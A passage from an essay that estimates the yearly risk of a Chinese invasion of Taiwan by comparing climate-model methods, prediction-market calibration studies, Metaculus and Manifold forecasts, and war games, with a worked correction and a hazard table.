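Climate economists can draw on physical models, which people who study war lack. A modeller can run an ocean model many times and count how often the circulation collapses, but nobody can check the resulting probabilities against reality. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) explains that the outcome of a real tipping event is known only once it has happened, so researchers have to test their warning methods largely on model output. The tests must include cases where nothing tips, or the methods will look better than they are.

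Suppose a warning sign appears before 90 percent of collapses but also in 20 percent of systems that don't collapse. If 5 percent of systems collapse, a system that shows the sign has only a 19 percent chance of collapsing. It is easy to overestimate the risk of war in the same way. Landing exercises would probably precede a Chinese invasion, but China has held many without invading.

Climate modellers rely on experts for probabilities they can't derive from physics, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that these "vary greatly". *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) reports that Nordhaus gave a collapse of the Atlantic circulation a probability of 0.6 percent with 3 °C of warming in 2090. The experts in the survey behind DSICE put it at 22 percent by 2200 under medium warming. Their estimate is more than thirty times higher, and the later date explains some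 of the difference but hardly all of it.

Betting markets have one clear advantage, which is that many of their questions have already been settled. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on two large markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, to compare prices with outcomes. Le fitted the equation

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds implied by the price

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln[p/(1 − p)]. If a is 0 and b is 1, prices are accurate probabilities. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50 percent, so unlikely events look too likely. For political questions on Kalshi more than a month from closing, b was 1.73.

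This bias arises partly because bets tie up money. Suppose a contract that pays a dollar if war comes within four years costs 20 cents, and a skeptic thinks the true chance is 10 percent. Betting against war costs 80 cents and returns 90 cents on average, or about 3 percent a year. The skeptic would do better with a safe bond at 4 percent, so the price stays too high.

*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) used AI models as traders to test whether paying interest on bets makes long-running markets more accurate. Lengthening the wait for a payout from four days to two years biased prices by only 0.72 percentage points, compared with 4.7 to 10.9 points in an earlier study of real markets. Paying interest removed about 83 percent of the loss in accuracy. Kalshi and Polymarket now pay interest, but it is too early to tell how well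 it works there, and simulated traders may be more rational than real ones.

We can use Le's result to correct the play-money odds in the worked example. With b at 1.73 and a at zero, 22 percent becomes 10 percent and 37 percent becomes 28 percent. The correction is rough because Le studied real-money markets, and many of the political questions were about elections, not wars.

Other forecasts provide a check. casens (2022), in *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?*, put the question to users of Metaculus, a forecasting site without betting. In November 2025 they gave a 10 percent chance of an invasion before 2028. On a related question, Metaculus users gave a 40 percent chance of a full-scale blockade before 2030, though only 90 people had answered. In May 2026 Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* stood at 32 percent,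 down from 37. The survival formula turns all of these into yearly hazards:

| Forecast | Event | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, odds from the worked example | Invasion in 2028 or 2029 | 10.7% |
| The same odds after correction | Invasion in 2028 or 2029 | 11.5% |
| Manifold, May 2026 | Invasion before 2030 | 11% |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | Invasion in 2026 or 2027 | 5% |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | Full-scale blockade before 2030 | 12% |

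The correction halves the chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 but hardly changes the hazard in the two years after that. A constant hazard of 11 percent a year would lower the chance of an invasion before 2030 from 37 to 32 percent in about eight months, because less time would be left, so the same fall on Manifold doesn't show that the danger has eased.

The 5 percent a year in the worked example matches the Metaculus figure for an invasion. It looks low if a blockade alone could cut off the chip supply, though the blockade figure comes from far fewer forecasters.

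*Tipping elements and climate-economic shocks* (2016) warns that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works poorly when experts disagree too much about probabilities, and suggests looking for policies that do reasonably well across the whole range of their estimates. The plant abroad in the earlier example is such a policy, since it is worth building at any hazard in the table.

Market prices can also reflect secret information. *Prediction Market Odds* (Francis, 2026) reports that large Polymarket bets on unlikely military events have won 52 percent of the time, which suggests that some bettors had seen classified plans. Such leaks could make prices more accurate shortly before an attack, but they are little help in forecasting a war that nobody has yet decided to start.

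War games are the closest equivalent to running a climate model many times, but they are a poor source of probabilities because the organizers choose the starting situation and the rules, and the players know that nobody will die. The commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* asked the team behind AI 2027 to publish the rules of its tabletop exercises. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how much a player's decision to invade Taiwan was due to the design of the game. The games are more useful for exploring what governments and AI companies might do after the chips stop arriving, which neither betting odds nor a hazard rate can show.
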